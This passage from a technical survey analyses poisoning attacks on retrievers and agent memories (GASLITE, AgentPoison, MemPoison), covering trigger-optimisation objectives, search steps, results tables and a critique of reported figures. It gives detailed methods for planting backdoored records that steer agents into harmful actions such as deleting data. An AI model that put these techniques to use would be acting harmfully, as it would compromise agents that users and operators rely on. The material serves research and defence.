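The search builds on HotFlip, with three changes. It averages the gradient over 50 random variants of the suffix, which makes the prediction less dependent on one point. It reuses that gradient to swap tokens at 20 positions in turn, testing 128 candidates at each. It also discards any token sequence that changes when converted to text and back. This last check matters because the attacker can insert only text, which a tokeniser may split into different tokens from those the search chose. In a test on E5, a popular open retriever, one passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of the queries used to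 compute it. The figure was 71.2% without averaged gradients and 74.4% without the text check.

### Three levels of knowledge

Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish attackers by what they know about future queries.

An attacker who knows the exact query can target it with one passage containing the payload and a computed suffix. In tests of 50 queries on nine retrievers, this passage ranked first every time. Pasting the query after the payload instead put the passage in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever, so this easy task does not always require a computed suffix.

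An attacker who knows only the topic of future queries needs text that will be retrieved for queries they haven't seen. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this on eight topics, including vaccines, mortgages and a brand of phone. For each topic, they used half of the real queries to build the attack and the other half to test it. Using queries generated by a language model instead of the real sample sometimes worked about as well.

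An attacker who knows almost nothing targets every kind of query. In this case, the attack used a sample of 25,000 varied queries and was tested on the same set of about 7,000 queries as corpus poisoning.

The table shows the share of unseen queries with at least one poisoned passage in the top ten results. Ten poisoned passages make up roughly 0.0001% of the corpus, and 100 make up about 0.001%.

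| Retriever | Similarity | GASLITE, one topic, 1 passage | GASLITE, one topic, 10 passages | GASLITE, any query, 100 passages | Corpus poisoning, any query, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% | 4.4% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% | 2.3% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.1% |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% | 1.4% |
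| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% | 5.1% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Ten optimised passages can reach most queries about a single topic on six of the nine retrievers. When the queries are varied, 100 passages achieve much less, except on the original Contriever, which is consistent with the geometry. Earlier studies often tested attacks on Contriever, so anyone who read only those studies would have overestimated the danger to other retrievers.

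GASLITE clearly beats the older method, corpus poisoning, but some of the gap comes from testing corpus poisoning under conditions it was not designed for. Corpus poisoning assumes direct control over the tokens, and many of its passages changed when Ben-Tov and Sharif turned them into text. Its results improved when they fed the tokens in directly, though GASLITE stayed ahead. In other respects the comparison favoured corpus poisoning, which had access to the corpus and the correct answers and used slightly more computing time. GASLITE's advantage also shrinks on resistant retrievers. On MiniLM, with one passage per topic, GASLITE reached 12.4% of queries and corpus poisoning reached 8.2%.

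Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated what a perfect search would achieve, by placing vectors at the centres of the clusters without finding text for them. For varied queries, 100 such vectors would reach 47.1% on E5, about five times GASLITE's result, so better optimisation could show E5 to be considerably more vulnerable. On MiniLM they would reach only 1.3%, so a better search for the same targets would barely help. MiniLM's resistance seems to come from how its embeddings are arranged.

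A search takes a little under an hour per passage on a consumer graphics card, but the attacker can reuse the result. Ben-Tov and Sharif took ten passages computed from MS MARCO queries about Harry Potter and inserted them into the text of the novels in OpenWebUI, an open-source chat application. The program split the books into pieces by its own rules, which often mixed the passages with genuine text. The payload still appeared among the top three pieces for 13 of 20 new questions (65%), compared with 5% when they inserted it without a suffix. The model gave a negative answer about the character in 7 cases (35%). Twenty questions are enough to show that the passages can still work in a real pipeline, but too few to give a precise rate.

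### Anisotropy

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles. For random embeddings of 768 numbers, the typical cosine similarity would be around $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04. Many retrievers produce much higher similarities, even for unrelated texts. In the single-query tests by Ben-Tov and Sharif, toxic statements and unrelated search queries had an average similarity of 0.69 on E5 and 0.40 on GTR-T5, but 0.02 on MiniLM and 0.00 on aMPNet. E5's embeddings are concentrated in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. A space whose embeddings are spread evenly in all directions is isotropic.

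Crowding makes it easier for one passage to be close to many queries. In the formula above, if four queries are at right angles, one passage can have a similarity of 0.5 to each. If every pair of queries already has a similarity of 0.7, the passage can reach 0.88 to each of the four. Crowding also brings genuine records closer to the queries, so the threshold rises too. The advantage for the attacker is that a single vector near the centre of the cone may rank highly for many queries at once, which researchers call hubness.

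The four retrievers above fall in the expected order. One passage per topic reached 43% of queries on E5, 17% on GTR-T5, 12% on MiniLM and 5% on aMPNet. Arctic is an exception. The attack reached 51% of queries on it, although its similarity between queries and unrelated statements was only 0.17. The choice of texts may explain this. When Wang and colleagues compared random pairs of texts of the same kind, Arctic was among the most crowded retrievers they tested.

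Dot-product retrievers have a further weakness because a dot product grows with the length of the vectors, whereas cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. A passage with a very long embedding can therefore score well for queries in many directions. In one example from Ben-Tov and Sharif, Contriever-MS scored a query at 2.36 against itself, 1.97 against the best genuine passage and 4.29 against the poisoned passage. Zhang and colleagues also found dot-product retrieval particularly vulnerable. Unusually long embeddings make such passages easier to detect, and a later section covers detectors based on geometry.

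### Does crowding help triggers transfer?

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's retriever has to optimise the text on a surrogate retriever. GASLITE's passages mostly transferred within model families, such as between the two versions of Contriever, or between E5 and Arctic, which was built on E5. Wang and colleagues found much wider transfer among eight retrievers for MemPoison, which puts its trigger in both the stored record and the query. This shared trigger probably explains much of the difference, because two texts that contain the same unusual phrase tend to have similar embeddings on any model, whereas a GASLITE passage needs an embedding close to those of queries it may share few words with.

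Some target retrievers were still more vulnerable than others, and Wang and colleagues examined whether anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions, could explain why. They drew 5,000 random pairs of texts from LongMemEval, a dataset for testing the long-term memory of chat assistants, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair on different retrievers. Similarity was high for ANCE, E5 and Arctic and low for MiniLM and aMPNet. They then plotted each retriever's anisotropy against how often it ranked the poisoned record first when the trigger came from another model. More anisotropic retrievers tended to be more vulnerable, and aMPNet was the hardest target.

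The 5,000 pairs make each retriever's anisotropy score precise, but the correlation rests on only eight retrievers. With eight points, even an observed correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.96. The points are also not independent. If the Arctic model was a descendant of E5, as it was in the GASLITE tests, two of the three most crowded retrievers are related and may share a weakness unrelated to crowding. Retrievers also differ in training data, size and how they combine word vectors into one embedding, and any of these could affect both anisotropy and vulnerability.

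The two studies used different attacks but found an effect in the same direction, which makes coincidence less likely. Neither shows that crowding causes the weakness, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave that question to future work. An experiment could test this by training two copies of one retriever on the same data, pushing only one towards evenly spread embeddings, and attacking both. Evenly spread embeddings might still not stop a trigger. When Wang and colleagues plotted embeddings from MiniLM, one of the least crowded models, texts with the MemPoison trigger still formed a tight cluster apart from the genuine records.

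### Fuller stores and keyword search

A defender can also raise the threshold $s_K(q)$ by storing more correct answers. Zhang and colleagues added more correct texts for each question in their datasets. On Natural Questions, this cut AgentPoison's success at causing refusals from 99% to 5% and its retrieval score from 1.00 to 0.09. This works where correct answers are plentiful, as in an encyclopaedia, but an agent's memory may hold only a few records about a rare situation.

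Another option is hybrid retrieval, which combines embeddings with a keyword search such as BM25. BM25 scores a record by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Wang and colleagues suggest that hybrid retrieval could make triggers transfer less well, but they leave testing this to later work. Based on how the two methods score records, the effect would probably depend heavily on the kind of attack.

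Hybrid retrieval merges an embedding ranking with a keyword ranking. A common method gives a passage $1/(60+r)$ points for rank $r$ in each list and adds the points. A passage that ranks first by embedding but is missing from the keyword list gets 1/61, or 0.016, while a genuine passage ranked tenth on both lists gets 2/70, or 0.029. Hybrid retrieval should therefore lower the rank of computed nonsense that shares no words with the queries. An attacker who knows the topic could add likely questions to the passage, though this would leave less room for the suffix. Phantom's attacker could include the chosen name, but genuine documents about that person also contain it and would compete on both lists.

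For a trigger that appears in both the query and the poisoned entry, keyword search might even help the attacker. Suppose the trigger contains a word that occurs in only 20 of the driving agent's 23,000 records, all of them poisoned. In a standard version of BM25, a word found in $n$ of $N$ records has the weight

$$\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\Big)$$

This gives 7.0 for the trigger word and 0.7 for a word found in half of the records. The poisoned entries could then top the keyword list as well as the embedding list. Keyword search ignores embeddings, so hybrid retrieval might still return these entries when the trigger transfers badly to the agent's embedding model. A trigger made of common words would gain much less, because those words also appear in many genuine records.

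## AgentPoison: its objective, its search and its results

In AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues search for a phrase that moves any query containing it into a separate region of embedding space, away from the genuine records. The poisoned keys contain the same phrase, so they end up there too. Unlike in corpus poisoning, the attacker therefore doesn't need a passage that is close to many unrelated queries.

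### The threat model

The attacker can add a few entries to the agent's memory, leaving the genuine entries unchanged. The attacker also has white-box access to the retriever's encoder, because the search needs its gradients. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this requirement as a limitation but argue that an attacker without such access could compute the trigger on a public encoder. The attacker needs only query access to the language model.

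The algorithm also uses information that the written threat model leaves out. One input is the set of cluster centres for the genuine keys, found by running k-means on the embeddings in the memory. An attacker who can write to a memory but can't read it would have to estimate the centres from similar data. This may be easy for the driving agent, whose 23,000 experiences come from a published dataset, but a hospital's records are private. The experiments don't measure how much a poor estimate would weaken the trigger.

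The attack also requires the agent's memory to store each poisoned entry as the attacker wrote it, which agents with selective memory do not do. The trigger must also reach the agent in a live query. Chen and colleagues allow it anywhere in the query but do not specify who puts it there.

### Four losses

The attacker's two goals are hard to optimise directly. A record is either among the $K$ nearest or it isn't, so a tiny change in the trigger's word vectors usually makes no difference to what the agent retrieves, and the gradient gives no direction. Chen and colleagues replace the goals with a constrained problem:

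$$\min_x\ L_{\mathrm{uni}}(x)+\lambda L_{\mathrm{cpt}}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\mathrm{tar}}(x)\le\eta_{\mathrm{tar}},\ \ L_{\mathrm{coh}}(x)\le\eta_{\mathrm{coh}}$$

Here $x$ is the trigger, $\lambda$ weights the second loss relative to the first, and the two $\eta$ values are upper limits. The search computes the losses on a sample of $n$ ordinary queries $q_1,\dots,q_n$, each with the trigger inserted.

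The uniqueness loss is low when triggered queries are far from the genuine records. Let $c_1,\dots,c_N$ be the cluster centres of the genuine keys. Then

$$L_{\mathrm{uni}}(x)=-\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert E(q_j\oplus x)-c_i\rVert$$

This is the negative of the average distance from a triggered query to a cluster centre, so a larger distance gives a lower loss.

The compactness loss is low when triggered queries are close to one another:

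$$L_{\mathrm{cpt}}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert E(q_j\oplus x)-\bar{E}(x)\rVert$$

where $\bar{E}(x)$ is the average embedding of the triggered queries. A new query with the trigger should then fall into the same cluster as the poisoned keys.

The target-action loss measures how readily the language model produces the target action $a_m$:

$$L_{\mathrm{tar}}(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_{\mathrm{LLM}}\big(a_m\mid q_j\oplus x,\ \mathcal{E}_K(q_j\oplus x,D'(x))\big)$$

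The poisoned memory is written $D'(x)$ because its keys contain the trigger. Each new candidate phrase changes the queries and the poisoned keys together.

The coherence loss measures how well the triggered text reads. If $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the tokens of a query with the trigger in it, the loss for that query is

$$L_{\mathrm{coh}}(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

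AgentPoison's coherence loss is the average negative log-probability of the query's tokens under GPT-2, a small surrogate model. This equals the logarithm of perplexity, so the driving agent's perplexity of 14.8 corresponds to a loss of about 2.7. Because the average covers the whole query, a six-token trigger affects it less in a long road description than in a short question.

### A worked example in two dimensions

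Suppose each embedding is a vector of two numbers with length 1. The memory holds genuine keys at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and a poisoned key at (−0.6, 0.8). The trigger moves a query to (−0.8, 0.6), and a query without the trigger is at (0.96, 0.28). Cosine similarity equals the dot product for vectors of length 1, so the triggered query's similarity to the poisoned key is (−0.8)(−0.6) + (0.6)(0.8) = 0.96.

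| Query | Genuine key (1, 0) | Genuine key (0.8, 0.6) | Poisoned key (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger | −0.80 | −0.28 | 0.96 |
| Without trigger | 0.96 | 0.94 | −0.35 |

An agent that retrieves one record gets the poisoned one when the trigger is present and a genuine one otherwise. If the two genuine keys are also the cluster centres, the average distance to them is 1.75 for the query with the trigger and 0.32 for the one without. The uniqueness loss rewards this greater distance.

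Triggered queries must also lie close to the poisoned key, as well as far from the genuine ones. Suppose the same trigger sent a second query to (0, −1). Its average distance from the genuine keys would be 1.60, the same as the poisoned key's. But its similarity to the poisoned key would be −0.8, compared with 0 for the genuine key at (1, 0), so the agent would retrieve the genuine record. The compactness loss penalises this separation. It is 0.14 for the poisoned key and the first triggered query, and 0.95 for the poisoned key and the second.

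AgentPoison's losses measure distances between embeddings, but its retriever compares them by cosine similarity. The two measures agree when every embedding has length 1, because then $\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2-2\cos(a,b)$. The published formulas do not rescale the embeddings to a common length. If lengths vary, a trigger could lower the uniqueness loss by making embeddings longer without changing their direction, which leaves cosine similarity unchanged. The uniqueness loss also averages over all clusters, while retrieval depends on the nearest records, so a trigger that places embeddings near one small cluster could still get a good score.

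In practice, the losses separate triggered queries from genuine ones. For each of five encoders, Chen and colleagues plotted the embeddings during the search, and within 15 rounds the triggered queries had moved closer together and away from the genuine ones.

### The search, step by step

The search changes one token at a time, as in HotFlip, and treats the two limits as filters on the candidates:

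1. A language model writes a starting phrase that suits the agent's task.
2. The search picks a position in the phrase at random and uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist the 500 tokens that should lower $L_{\mathrm{uni}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{cpt}}$ the most.
3. It draws 100 of these tokens at random, with better odds for those that give a more coherent query.
4. It discards candidates that fail a test on the target action.
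5. It keeps the best $b$ of the remaining phrases, provided they improve on the previous round, and goes back to step 2.

In the first version of the paper, from July 2024, Chen and colleagues wrote the estimate in step 2 with the current token's word vector. As printed, that formula gives every replacement the same score. The version in the NeurIPS proceedings uses the replacement's word vector, which is the part of HotFlip's formula that varies between candidates.

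Step 3 replaces the coherence limit. The right value for $\eta_{\mathrm{coh}}$ depends heavily on the data, so Chen and colleagues set no fixed limit and instead make coherent tokens more likely to be drawn. A rather incoherent token can therefore still be chosen if it is good in other respects. The printed formula draws tokens according to a softmax of the loss itself, which would favour the least coherent ones, but the accompanying text makes clear that they intended the opposite.

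The test in step 4 needs no gradient, so it also works with a language model whose parameters are hidden. Early phrases rarely produce the target action often enough, so a candidate survives if it meets the limit or does no worse than the phrase from the previous round. Suppose the attacker wants a probability of 0.8 and the current phrase gives 0.30. A candidate at 0.35 survives, but one at 0.25 doesn't. Later, when the current phrase gives 0.90, a candidate at 0.82 survives because it is still above the limit. The paper lists $\eta_{\mathrm{tar}}=0.8$, but $L_{\mathrm{tar}}$ is the negative of a probability and never exceeds 0, so every candidate would pass if that number were taken literally. The intended limit is presumably −0.8.

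When the model reveals only its answers, the attacker can run it repeatedly and count how often the target action appears. Chen and colleagues prove that the count comes within $\epsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\gamma$ if the number of samples satisfies

$$N\ge\frac{64}{\epsilon^2}\Big(2d\ln\frac{12}{\epsilon}+\ln\frac{4}{\gamma}\Big)$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the set of functions involved. The theorem shows that the number of samples grows no faster than a polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, but it is a poor guide to practice. For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, it asks for about 89,000 samples even when $d=1$. To check one fixed trigger to the same accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, requires only 185.

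Step 5 makes the method a beam search in principle, but the conference version lists a beam size of 1, so the experiments apparently kept a single phrase per round, as GCG does. The first version gave no beam size. Neither list of settings includes $\lambda$, so anyone repeating the experiments from the paper alone would have to guess it.

The target test probably accounts for most of the computation. With 100 candidates and a batch of 64 queries, it could need 6,400 calls to the language model per round, or 6.4 million over the 1,000 rounds that the paper lists. The experiments may have needed far fewer calls, since Chen and colleagues plot only 30 rounds of the search for the question-answering agent.

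### Three agents and four rival attacks

One of the three agents that Chen and colleagues attacked answers questions using ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and looking things up. Its questions come from StrategyQA, a dataset of questions that take several steps of common-sense reasoning to answer.

| Agent | Records in memory | Poisoned entries | Poison rate | Trigger length | Stated number of test queries |
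|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% | 6 tokens | 250 |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 5 tokens | 229 |
| Health records | About 700 | 2 | About 0.3% | 2 tokens | 100 |

The abstract's claim of a poison rate below 0.1% holds for the first two agents, but the rate for the health-record agent is nearly three times that limit. The number of poisoned entries is tiny in all three cases, and it probably matters more than the rate to an attacker who has to plant them one by one.

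The health-record agent used in the tests differs from the one its developers described. *EHRAgent* originally had four stored experiences and added more as it worked. Nearly every attack succeeded against a memory that small, so Chen and colleagues filled it with 700 experiences from successful runs to make the test harder. They also had to change how the agent retrieves experiences. According to *EHRAgent* (2024), the original agent compares questions by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, and uses no embeddings.

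A trigger in both the query and the poisoned key would still help under that rule, but by no more than the trigger's length. Suppose a question is 12 edits away from a genuine key and 40 away from the question in a poisoned key. Adding a 15-character trigger raises the distance to the genuine key to at most 27 and leaves the distance to the poisoned key at 40, so the genuine key is still closer. The results for health records therefore apply to an agent with embedding retrieval and can't be assumed to hold for the original agent.

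The driving agent's poisoned entries were true apart from the trigger. For the other two agents, Chen and colleagues replaced the correct response with a harmful one, which makes the poisoned entries easier for an auditor to notice.

The AgentPoison paper tests every attack with two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and two kinds of retriever. The Llama model has 70 billion parameters, except in the driving agent, which uses a fine-tuned version with 8 billion. One kind of retriever learns by contrastive training, and the other learns end to end with a language model, from how much the retrieved text helps that model predict the right output. For the driving agent, both retrievers were trained on driving data because its queries consist largely of numbers. The other agents use two existing encoders, DPR and REALM.

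AgentPoison compares its attack with GCG, AutoDAN, BadChain and corpus poisoning in twelve settings, one for each combination of three agents, two language models and two retrievers. None of the other four methods was designed to plant a triggered backdoor in an agent's memory, so the comparison shows what an objective designed for that task adds to existing tools.

### Main results

The table gives averages over the twelve settings, calculated from the published figures.

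| Attack | Retrieval success | End-to-end success | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66% |
| AgentPoison | 81% | 63% | 66% |
| Corpus poisoning | 58% | 49% | 60% |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 44% | 61% |
| BadChain | 27% | 42% | 62% |
| GCG | 20% | 39% | 63% |

AgentPoison had the highest retrieval success in all twelve settings and the highest end-to-end success in eleven. It was the only attack that left average benign accuracy unchanged. Corpus poisoning came second on retrieval but lowered accuracy by six points.

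AgentPoison's lead over GCG and BadChain is much smaller in end-to-end success than in retrieval. It retrieved poisoned records four times as often as GCG but caused the final harm only 1.6 times as often. BadChain, which uses no optimisation, had a third of AgentPoison's retrieval success but two thirds of its end-to-end success.

AgentPoison claims in its abstract an average attack success rate of at least 80% "on each agent" and a loss of benign accuracy of at most 1%. The per-agent averages, again calculated from the published figures, do not support this.

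| Agent | Retrieval success | End-to-end success | Change in benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 81.2% | 57.5% | −0.4 points |
| Question answering | 63.8% | 68.5% | −1.8 points |
| Health records | 98.4% | 61.6% | +2.0 points |

The abstract in the latest version of AgentPoison still reports 80% success. Only retrieval success comes near that figure, and for the question-answering agent it was below 70% in every setting. End-to-end success did not exceed 72.5% for any agent.

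The paper also reports an average drop in benign accuracy of 0.74%. The twelve published pairs of figures yield this number only if every rise in accuracy counts as a drop of zero. If gains offset losses, the average change is almost zero, which looks better for the attack but hides a four-point fall for the question-answering agent with Llama 3 and REALM. The gains on health records are probably due to chance, since there is no obvious reason for poisoned records to improve an agent's answers.

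### How much harm comes from the backdoor

Some of the harm counted as end-to-end success would happen without the attack. Chen and colleagues report no end-to-end rate for an unattacked agent, so readers can't tell directly from their results how much to subtract.

AgentPoison's figures for the driving agent allow a rough estimate of how often an attack would succeed end to end if its backdoor never worked. Multiplying an attack's retrieval success by its action success gives the share of queries on which the backdoor worked as planned. With GPT-3.5 and the contrastive retriever, this share ranges from 14% for GCG to 55% for AgentPoison, while end-to-end success rises only from 37.8% to 56.8%. The other three attacks lie close to a straight line between these two. Extending the line to a share of zero gives an end-to-end rate of about 31%.

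The 31% could be ordinary planning error, since the agent may also plan a path too far from the correct one when it isn't under attack. In that case, the backdoor adds only about 26 percentage points. But the 31% could also include queries that retrieved a mixture of poisoned and genuine records. These don't count as successful retrieval, though the agent may still have chosen a poisoned record. Testing the agent without an attack would distinguish between these two explanations.

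The health-record results with Llama 3 are harder to explain. With the contrastive retriever, AgentPoison retrieved only poisoned records on 100% of queries and BadChain on 31.1%, but both had an end-to-end success rate of 65.6%. Corpus poisoning reached 72.1%. With REALM, AgentPoison produced the target action after 7.7% of successful retrievals, but 68.9% of queries ended in harm, meaning a command that deletes data. An agent should hardly ever issue such a command by accident. Perhaps the model copied it from a retrieved record without first stating the plan that counts as the target action. That could explain AgentPoison's figures with REALM, but not its tie with BadChain, which retrieved far fewer poisoned records.

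Small samples may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues state that they tested the health-record agent on 100 queries, but every end-to-end rate would then be a whole-number percentage unless they averaged repeated runs. Most of the Llama 3 figures for this agent instead match fractions of 61, such as 40/61 for 65.6% and 44/61 for 72.1%. For question answering with GPT-3.5, the benign accuracies of 66.7% and 65.7% match 66/99 and 65/99, but no count out of 229. If the samples were this small, corpus poisoning led AgentPoison by four queries in the Llama 3 test, and the drop in question-answering accuracy was a single question.

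With about 100 queries, a rate near 60% has a standard error of roughly five points. AgentPoison's large retrieval advantage and its average end-to-end advantage are both well above that, but many of the differences within a single setting are not.

### What each loss contributes

Chen and colleagues removed one loss at a time, using GPT-3.5 and the contrastive retriever, to find out which parts of the objective matter. Each cell gives retrieval success followed by end-to-end success.

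| Version | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.0% / 56.8% | 65.5% / 58.6% | 98.9% / 58.3% |
| Without uniqueness | 57.4% / 51.0% | 25.5% / 42.0% | 65.6% / 37.7% |
| Without compactness | 63.0% / 54.0% | 38.6% / 47.0% | 82.0% / 59.0% |
| Without target action | 81.3% / 55.1% | 57.1% / 45.9% | 90.2% / 83.6% |
| Without coherence | 83.5% / 57.7% | 67.7% / 52.8% | 95.4% / 70.5% |

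The uniqueness loss matters most for retrieval. Removing it lowered retrieval success by 23 to 40 points. The compactness loss came second, with a drop of 17 to 27 points when it was removed. Both losses appear to affect retrieval as the geometry suggests.

The uniqueness and compactness losses also protect benign accuracy. For all three agents, accuracy fell more without the uniqueness loss than without the compactness loss, although Chen and colleagues write that it is more sensitive to compactness. For question answering, it fell from 65.7% to 57.1% without the uniqueness loss and to 62.8% without the compactness loss. For health records, it fell from 72.9% to 65.6% and 72.5%, respectively.

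The target-action loss contributes much less than expected from its place in the objective. Without it, the driving agent's model still produced the target action after 61.8% of successful retrievals, compared with 68.5% for the full method. The differences for the other two agents were under two percentage points. The change in the model's behaviour seems to come mostly from the payload in the retrieved records.

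Removing this loss lowered end-to-end success by 13 points for question answering but raised it from 58.3% to 83.6% for health records. The 25-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is more than three standard errors even with the smaller samples. The model planned to delete data about equally often in both cases (97.9% and 96.7% of successful retrievals), so the difference must arise between the plan and the database command. The search has no loss for that stage, and the paper does not discuss the result.

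The comparison may also mix different sets of queries. The full method's health-record figures mostly match fractions with a denominator of 96, while those for the reduced versions mostly match fractions with a denominator of 61. Running all five versions on the same queries would show whether the target-action loss hinders the attack.

Removing the coherence loss raised retrieval success by 3.5 points for the driving agent and 2.2 points for the question-answering agent. But the loss lowers perplexity for all three agents, most of all for the health-records agent, where average perplexity was 955 without it and 505 with it.

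### One entry, one token

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned entries and the length of the trigger. A single entry gave an average retrieval success of 62.0%, and a one-token trigger gave 79.0%. Benign accuracy stayed at 90% or above throughout.

The project page for *AgentPoison* (2024) claims at least 60% success with "only a single poisoning instance with a single-token trigger". But the paper tested these conditions in separate experiments, one with a single poisoned entry and a four-token trigger, the other with 32 entries and a one-token trigger. It gives no figure for one entry and one token together.

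The 62% retrieval success with a single poisoned entry also conflicts with the strict rule, which requires all $K$ retrieved records to be poisoned. One entry can satisfy that rule only when $K=1$, and the driving agent retrieves several records, so it should score zero. Either Chen and colleagues changed $K$ to 1 for this test, or they counted a success whenever the poisoned entry was among the results, as one of their formulas suggests. Under the looser rule, the agent retrieved the poisoned record along with genuine ones in 62% of cases.

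The same problem may affect the main results for health records. The original *EHRAgent* starts with four examples and replaces them with four retrieved ones. If the attacked version also retrieved four, two poisoned entries could never fill the list, yet retrieval success was between 96.7% and 100%. So the attacked version may have retrieved only one or two records. The paper does not state $K$ for any of the three agents.

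### Transfer to other retrievers

Chen and colleagues tested whether triggers transfer between five encoders: DPR, ANCE and BGE, which were trained contrastively, and REALM and ORQA, which were trained end to end. They optimised a trigger on each encoder and tried it on the other four, for all three agents. They also tried the triggers on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which was available to them only through an API.

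AgentPoison concludes that the triggers generally transfer well, including to the OpenAI model, and that they transfer best between encoders trained in the same way. The paper's explanation is that the search finds a phrase whose meaning sets it apart from the genuine records, so any encoder trained on similar text should also place the phrase in a region of its own.

The pattern fits this explanation, but it would also appear if some of the encoders were closely related. Dense retrievers are usually fine-tuned from BERT, an earlier language model, so they may share quirks as well as similar representations of word meaning. An encoder built from a different base model but trained on similar data would be a better test.

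A trigger should transfer to other encoders to some extent even without optimisation, because the query and the poisoned key share the same phrase. This effect can vary widely between encoders. On the question-answering agent with GPT-3.5, BadChain's unoptimised phrases reached 49.4% retrieval success with DPR but only 2.8% with REALM. AgentPoison, with a trigger computed for each encoder, reached 65.5% and 64.7% respectively. A transferred trigger's success is therefore best judged against that of an unoptimised phrase on the same encoder.

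## Triggers that must survive selective memory

AgentPoison works only if the agent stores each poisoned entry exactly as the attacker wrote it. A fixed knowledge base usually does this, but many newer agents have selective memory, which extracts, rewrites or discards incoming text before storing anything. Wang and colleagues designed MemPoison for such agents and measured how often AgentPoison still succeeds against them.

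### What selective memory stores

Conversations contain greetings, repetition and remarks that nobody will need again. A selective memory system uses a language model to turn each conversation into short, separate statements. Suppose a user mentions that she is flying to Lisbon on Tuesday, has had a dreadful week and is allergic to nuts. The system might store the flight and the allergy as two records and leave out the remark about her week. If she later moves the flight to Thursday, the system can update the first record instead of adding a third.

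The three systems in the MemPoison tests process conversations differently. A-Mem adds tags and a summary to each piece of dialogue and links it to related notes. LangMem, the memory component of the LangChain toolkit, converts a conversation into records with a set structure. Mem0 extracts the important facts, then uses them to update its existing records. All three retrieve records by embedding similarity.

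Suppose the attacker submits a text $m$ and the memory system turns it into $W(m)$. The retriever then compares queries with the embedding $E(W(m))$. With verbatim storage, $W(m)=m$, so the attacker knows what text the retriever will embed. AgentPoison's search brings the embeddings of texts that contain the trigger close together, but it does not determine $E(W(m))$ when $W$ changes the text. $W$ also provides no usable gradient, because it is a language model that outputs whole words.

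### AgentPoison after extraction and rewriting

Wang and colleagues built a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent, stored 2,000 genuine records in each agent's memory and held back 100 test questions per agent. The attacker had one conversation turn to plant one poisoned record. Storage succeeds if both the trigger and the payload are in the memory afterwards, and retrieval succeeds if the poisoned record ranks first for a triggered query. Each cell below gives AgentPoison's storage, retrieval and end-to-end success, in that order.

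| Memory | Personal assistant | Medical agent | Financial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 100% / 83% / 72% | 100% / 59% / 51% | 100% / 43% / 43% |
| A-Mem | 87% / 54% / 31% | 12% / 10% / 8% | 32% / 11% / 6% |
| LangMem | 63% / 2% / 2% | 79% / 0% / 0% | 46% / 0% / 0% |
| Mem0 | 57% / 3% / 2% | 7% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 0% |

End-to-end attack success fell from 43–72% with verbatim storage to 6–31% on A-Mem and 0–2% on the other two selective memory systems. MINJA's handwritten records succeeded in 1–26% of cases across all three.

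Wang and colleagues give three reasons for AgentPoison's failure. The memory system may drop the trigger, because a few odd words beside a statement about medication look like noise. It may store the trigger and the payload as separate records, since it splits conversations into single facts. A triggered query then retrieves the record with the trigger, which contains no payload. Or the system may reword the trigger, so the stored phrase no longer matches the one in the query.

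The paper does not report how often each failure occurs, but its table offers some hints. On LangMem, both parts were in memory after 46% to 79% of attempts, yet almost no query retrieved the poisoned record, which would be expected if the system had split or reworded the text. On Mem0, the medical and financial agents rarely stored both parts, so the system probably dropped the trigger.

When the attacker sent the payload without a trigger, the three systems still stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts, so selective memory did not protect the agents by recognising false information. The stored payload did no harm in these tests only because it never ranked first for a test question.

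Wang and colleagues were testing a rival's attack, AgentPoison, and had to adapt it because it normally writes to the memory directly. They describe the adaptation in a single sentence, although they have released their code. The adapted version wasn't obviously broken, since its retrieval success with verbatim storage and one poisoned record was 43% to 83%, and AgentPoison's developers reported 62% with one record on the driving agent. But the attack made no allowance for selective memory, and an attacker who knew the memory was selective would at least have changed the wording around the trigger.

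A separate attack on Mem0 supports the finding that rewriting destroys computed text. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used gradients to write false records that make an agent choose the riskier of two tools, with no trigger in the query. Their search edits one clause at a time, and the attack succeeded in 78.6% of tasks when they wrote the records straight into memory and in 71.4% when they planted them through conversation. When the search could edit words anywhere in the payload, the success rates were 52.8% and 16.8%. AgentPoison also picks its words one by one, whether or not they form a unit of meaning.

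### MemPoison's objectives

MemPoison uses a sentence in which the trigger and the payload depend on each other, so that a system that extracts facts should extract them together. It also makes the trigger resemble a name to protect it from rewording, because language models tend to leave names unchanged when they rewrite text.

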